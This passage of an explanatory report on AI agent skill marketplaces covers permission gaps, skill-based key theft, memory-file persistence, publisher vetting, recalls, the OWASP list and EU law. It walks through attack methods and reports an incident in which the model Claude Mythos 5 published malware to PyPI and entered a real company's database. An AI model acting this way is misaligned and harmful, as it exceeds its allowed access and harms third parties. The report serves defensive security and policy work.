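If the script runs with the user's full access, the developer probably notices nothing. A file sandbox helps only if it blocks reading as well as writing, and Claude Code's standard settings still let commands read the key. A sandbox rule against reading the key file applies only to commands, so if the theft were an instruction in SKILL.md instead of a script, the agent might open the file with its own file tool. The developer needs a separate permission rule to prevent that.

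Network limits block the transfer unless the developer allows the attacker's address, which Claude Code asks about in its normal mode. A developer who approves without thinking lets the script send out the key. A stricter setting refuses all unlisted addresses without asking. The script could still hide the key in the formatted report, and the key would leak if the developer emailed the report to someone.

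Brokering removes that last risk, since the report would contain only the placeholder. But a developer who uses AWS for other work may have approved its address for the whole session. The formatting script can then use the broker too, even though it doesn't need AWS. The developer could avoid this by running the skill in a separate session without access to AWS.

### Harm within the permissions a task needs

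A permission system has to allow the access a task requires. A formatting skill must be able to read and edit a document, so it can also alter a price or replace the bank account number on an invoice. It can do this without a key or a network connection, and the developer may then unknowingly send the altered invoice to a customer.

RuntimeTickets would also have trouble with this attack, because an altered invoice can still go to the right customer, in the right format and only once. The researchers' collection included eight pairs of skills for testing false or biased content, but the live tests used only one, so the perfect score is weak evidence of protection against this kind of harm. Money-radar, the skill that sent users to affiliate links, likewise did its damage through the advice people had asked for.

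Users can make such harm easier to notice and undo. The developer can compare the report with the original, and a program can list every change that isn't just formatting. Claude Cowork can let an agent edit the files in a folder but not delete them, though users still need a backup to recover text the agent has overwritten. A payment tool can have a low spending limit and a fixed list of recipients.

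It is worth having a person check the exact content of any action that nobody can undo, such as a large payment or a message to a customer, just before it goes out. A user who sees three approval requests a week is much more likely to read them than one who sees fifty a day.

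## Who must keep a marketplace safe, and what have they done?

Publishers, marketplaces, agents and employers can each prevent harm that the others can't. A publisher writes a skill or tool, a marketplace lists it, an agent loads it, and an employer often owns the machine and accounts it uses.

| Party | What it controls | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The asset's contents and updates, and the security of the publishing account | What access the agent has on a user's machine |
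| Marketplace operator | Who can publish, what people find, and which warnings they see | Outside pages and copies that people have already installed |
| Agent maker | Default permissions, the sandbox, and how installing and uninstalling work | Whether an asset's author is honest |
| Employer | Approved assets, company credentials and the company network | Agents that employees install without telling anyone |
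| User | What to install, which accounts to connect and which actions to approve | Changes made after the user has looked |

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, lists duties for publishers, operators and users in the June draft of its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). Publishers should sign their skills and request few permissions. Operators should scan skills, verify publishers and remove malicious skills quickly. Users should install only from publishers they trust. The users' duty is the hardest to carry out, because people go to a marketplace to find skills from publishers they don't know.

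Sometimes no party deals with a security problem. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs anyone who finds a security flaw in a skill's own code to the publisher, because ClawHub doesn't maintain or patch other people's code. This works if the publisher responds, but nobody may be left to fix an abandoned skill. In AIR's landing-page test, neither the marketplaces nor the agents checked the outside page. Some software makers assume that users connect only to MCP servers they trust, while the marketplaces that OX studied did no vetting. Users are left to decide whether to trust a server, though they usually know the least about it.

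Agent makers have the most influence over how much damage an attack can do, since most people keep the default settings. The security company Adversa AI scored 100 agents on potential damage. Whether an agent can run tools and whether it runs them in a sandbox accounted for 76% of the differences in score, according to the company's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained*. Adversa AI designed the score, so the result may partly reflect what the company chose to count.

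Employers can restrict only the agents they know about. OWASP (2026) cites data from the security company Bitdefender showing that employees had installed OpenClaw on work devices without their security teams noticing.

### What a publisher needs

During the ClawHavoc campaign, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. The marketplace had no automatic scanning and no upload limit, and OWASP reports that the attackers added 341 skills in three days.

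ClawHub now keeps each new release out of search and downloads until it passes automated checks, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. A release never appears if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time. Updates go through the same checks, so a harmless first version no longer guarantees that the second will be published. A plugin whose name includes an owner's name must come from that owner's account, and authors can't label their skills "official", "verified" or "trusted".

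The audit compares the access a skill asks for with its stated purpose. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, it combines NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a Tencent scanner and ClawHub's own analysis. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, which the Tencent scanner can't read. Trail of Bits had hidden malicious code in such a file to get past scanners. Skills marked "Review" or "Warn" can still be legitimate, and users must decide whether to install them.

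ClawHub's check on publishers' GitHub accounts has changed less. According to a user-written guide on ClawHub, an account must be at least 14 days old, though OpenClaw's own publishing instructions give no number. An attacker can get around a minimum age by registering accounts in advance or stealing an old one.

Skills.sh has almost no requirements for listing a skill, since it includes any public skill that somebody has installed with Vercel's program. GitHub's command for releasing skills, *gh skill publish*, mostly checks their format, such as whether a skill has a name and a description.

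Users can still install a skill from skills.sh when one of the site's partner auditors has issued a warning about it. The site's *clawsec-clawhub-checker* (2026) page shows a medium-risk warning from Snyk for a skill that checks the reputation of other skills. The skill reads marketplace pages that anyone can write, so an attacker could put a prompt injection there.

### When the publisher is an AI

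Publishing rules generally assume that a person runs each account. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes a case in which its model Claude Mythos 5 published malware without anyone asking it to.

The model was doing a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It was also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released models.

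Claude needed an email address to register with PyPI and upload a malicious package, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried to pay for a number with credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but this failed. It then found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter a real security company's database.

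Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude had disregarded strong evidence that it wasn't and had acted recklessly, although it never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The incident shows that an AI agent can get through a sign-up process designed to slow people down, but a single incident is weak evidence of how often agents will publish malware.

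A minimum account age would have been a better obstacle than the email check. The test runs in the incidents Anthropic investigated lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so even ClawHub's old one-week rule would have stopped a newly registered account. The rule wouldn't stop an agent that runs for weeks or one that gains access to an existing account.

A marketplace could require every account to name a person or organization responsible for what it publishes. Banning AI publishers altogether would be hard to enforce and would inconvenience honest authors who let agents handle their releases. Banning a single account would do little to stop a model that can open another, but a company running the model can investigate, warn the victims and change how it runs the model. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

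### Removing a listing and recalling a skill

Marketplaces usually remove malicious skills once someone reports them. They took down all 157 that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. Any signed-in ClawHub user can report a listing, and ClawHub also checks publishers for signs of abuse every day. When the signs are strong enough, it sends a warning, and it may automatically ban the account if the problem continues.

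Taking down a listing stops new installations, but copies people already have, such as those of Karli's skills, can keep working. OpenClaw's *Security* promises a public announcement when a problem with ClawHub requires users to act, for example by replacing their passwords, but this helps only people who see the announcement and remember what they installed.

Uninstalling a malicious skill may not end the attack. OpenClaw keeps standing instructions about the agent's character in SOUL.md and notes from earlier sessions in MEMORY.md. A malicious skill can add an instruction to either file, and the agent will read it in later sessions even after the skill is uninstalled. OWASP reports that ClawHavoc skills did this. The uninstaller deletes the skill's folder but can't reliably tell which lines in other files came from the skill, because the agent and its skills all write under the user's account.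 Scheduled tasks and changed settings can survive for the same reason, and stolen passwords work until somebody changes them.

A working recall would need several parties to cooperate:

1. The marketplace publishes a signed list of the malicious versions and their hashes, and shares it with other marketplaces.
2. Each agent keeps an inventory of its skills and checks it against the list regularly. Adversa AI recommends recording every skill's name, version, hash, installation date and installer.
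3. The agent disables a recalled skill before loading even its description, and keeps a copy for investigators.
4. The agent shows the user what has changed in its memory, instructions, settings and scheduled tasks since the installation, so that the user can undo the harmful changes. This requires a backup from before the installation.
5. The user or employer cancels every credential the skill could have read.

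Firefox regularly downloads a blocklist from its maker, Mozilla, and disables the add-ons on it. Skills are harder to recall because users can edit their copies, which changes the hash that would identify them, and an agent may have copied the text elsewhere. Whoever controls a skill blocklist could also disable a harmless skill that a business depends on, so automatic recalls should probably cover only confirmed malware.

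When an agent runs inside another company's online service, the employer has no folder to inspect, so Adversa AI suggests looking at which accounts and apps the agent has permission to use.

### OWASP's list and official guidance

OWASP published version 1.0 of its list on 17 August 2026, according to Adversa AI, which helped review it. The table shows the ten risks and who can do the most about them, based on what each party controls.

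| OWASP risk | What it means | Who can do the most |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Malicious skills | The author intends harm | Marketplace operator |
| 2. Supply chain compromise | Someone tampers with a skill, its packages or its publisher's account | Publisher and operator |
| 3. Over-privileged skills | A skill has more access than its job requires | Agent maker |
| 4. Insecure metadata | The name or description misleads users or the agent | Operator |
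| 5. Untrusted external instructions | The agent obeys an outside page that can change | Publisher and agent maker |
| 6. Weak isolation | Skills run without a sandbox | Agent maker |
| 7. Update drift | Fixes never arrive, or bad updates install themselves | Agent maker and employer |
| 8. Poor scanning | Scanners miss attacks written in prose or hidden in unusual files | Operator |
| 9. No governance | Nobody knows which skills are installed or can withdraw them | Employer |
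| 10. Cross-platform reuse | Warnings and limits disappear when a skill moves to another agent | Agent makers together |

The June draft listed unsafe deserialization, a flaw in how programs read stored data, as the fifth risk. Its replacement fits the known attacks on skills, including AIR's, much better. The draft also rated two risks as critical. Version 1.0 leaves out ratings until OWASP finishes a separate scoring system, expected at the end of 2026, so the risks' numbering doesn't indicate which to deal with first.

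Adversa AI recommends starting with an inventory, then isolating each skill and giving it its own credentials, and scanning only near the end. Although Adversa offers a free tool for those first steps, the advice is sensible because isolation limits the damage from attacks that scanners miss. ClawHub uses this list to guide its audits, but it is voluntary, and no authority penalizes a marketplace that ignores it.

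Official guidance on skills is at an early stage. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. OWASP describes this as the US government's first formal request on the subject. Comments closed on 9 March. NIST's 2024 guidance for AI developers recommends checking the origin and integrity of models and datasets before using them and scanning them for malicious content. That advice suits downloaded models better than skills, which can harm users through ordinary prose.

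### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets legally binding security requirements for "products with digital elements", including software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026).

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform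 for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported in September that the reporting website was running.

The law also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, which could support a recall. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the reporting duty covers products sold before the rest of the law applies, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them.

A company that sells an agent in the EU is a manufacturer under this law. It would have to report a flaw like Plugin4Shell if criminals exploited it, but not if a researcher had only demonstrated it. A seller of a commercial plugin would also have to report a stolen account that an attacker used to send malware to the seller's customers.

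Much of what public marketplaces carry probably falls outside the law:

- **Free skills by hobbyists.** The law applies to products supplied as part of a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover open-source software that its author makes no money from.
- **Skills without code.** The law defines software as computer code. Whether a SKILL.md file written in ordinary prose counts is unclear.
- **Marketplaces that only host or link.** The law's preamble states that hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it on the market. A marketplace that sells skills may have duties as a distributor.
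- **Remote MCP servers.** The law covers remote processing if it is part of a product and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it. A stand-alone online service may not qualify.

The law gives lighter duties to stewards, the organizations that support open-source software for commercial use. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will report "once applicable", which probably means from December 2027, when the article that covers them takes effect.

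The law will do more to make agent companies disclose and fix flaws than to keep malicious skills off marketplaces, because attackers who publish malware anonymously won't report it.

### Open or reviewed publishing

Supporters of strict review can cite the ClawHavoc attack, which happened without it. OWASP cites the Chinese security company Antiy, which counted 1,184 ClawHavoc skills from only 12 accounts. Some stayed up for weeks. The marketplace saved the cost of review, while users had passwords and cryptocurrency stolen. Most users couldn't have judged the skills themselves because the fake documentation looked professional.

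Anthropic's software directory is an example of stricter admission. Developers must provide verified contact information and a test account with sample data, so that Anthropic's staff can check the software's functions. Anthropic also forbids hidden or encoded instructions. These requirements would make it harder for a fraudster to publish hundreds of skills, but they would also make it harder for a hobbyist to publish one useful script.

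One argument for open publishing is that many skills are harmless. Almost half of the listings that Pandey and colleagues scored had no apparent ability to do damage, and a long review of a skill such as a style guide does not make users safer. Automatic blocking also affects honest authors. The scanners that Adversa AI tested flagged between 9% and 62% of legitimate skills. ClawHub's checks have timed out on a skill with only one file, smaller than eight kilobytes, and under its current rules a timeout keeps a release from appearing.

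Review may also miss the most common causes of damage. Adversa AI collected nine publicly documented incidents with coding agents from June 2025 to July 2026, including wiped drives and a deleted company database. None involved a malicious skill, and in all nine, legitimate software had too much access and too few limits. But accidents like these are easier to notice than theft by a skill, which can go undetected. Zenity Labs found Karli's July campaign only in August, after the period Adversa AI covered.

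Nobody has directly compared harm on open and reviewed marketplaces. Still, some measures against mass campaigns put little burden on honest authors. Antiy's count averages nearly 100 skills per account, so a limit of a few new skills a week would have slowed the attackers considerably without affecting most authors. OpenClaw now bans bulk publishing of low-effort listings. Attackers could use more accounts, but that would take them more time and effort.

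Marketplaces could reserve human review for the skills with the most power. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, about a quarter of listings scored as highly or critically exposed. If the same share applied to the roughly 26,000 skills that ClawHub gained in March 2026, reviewers would have had about 6,700 to read. At ten minutes each, that would take roughly 1,100 hours, or seven reviewers working full-time for a month, not counting updates. A large company could easily afford this, but a free marketplace run by volunteers would need funding.

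A low-power skill can still give biased advice, so a marketplace that publishes such skills without human review needs an easy way to report them. It should also review a skill again when an update gives the skill more power.
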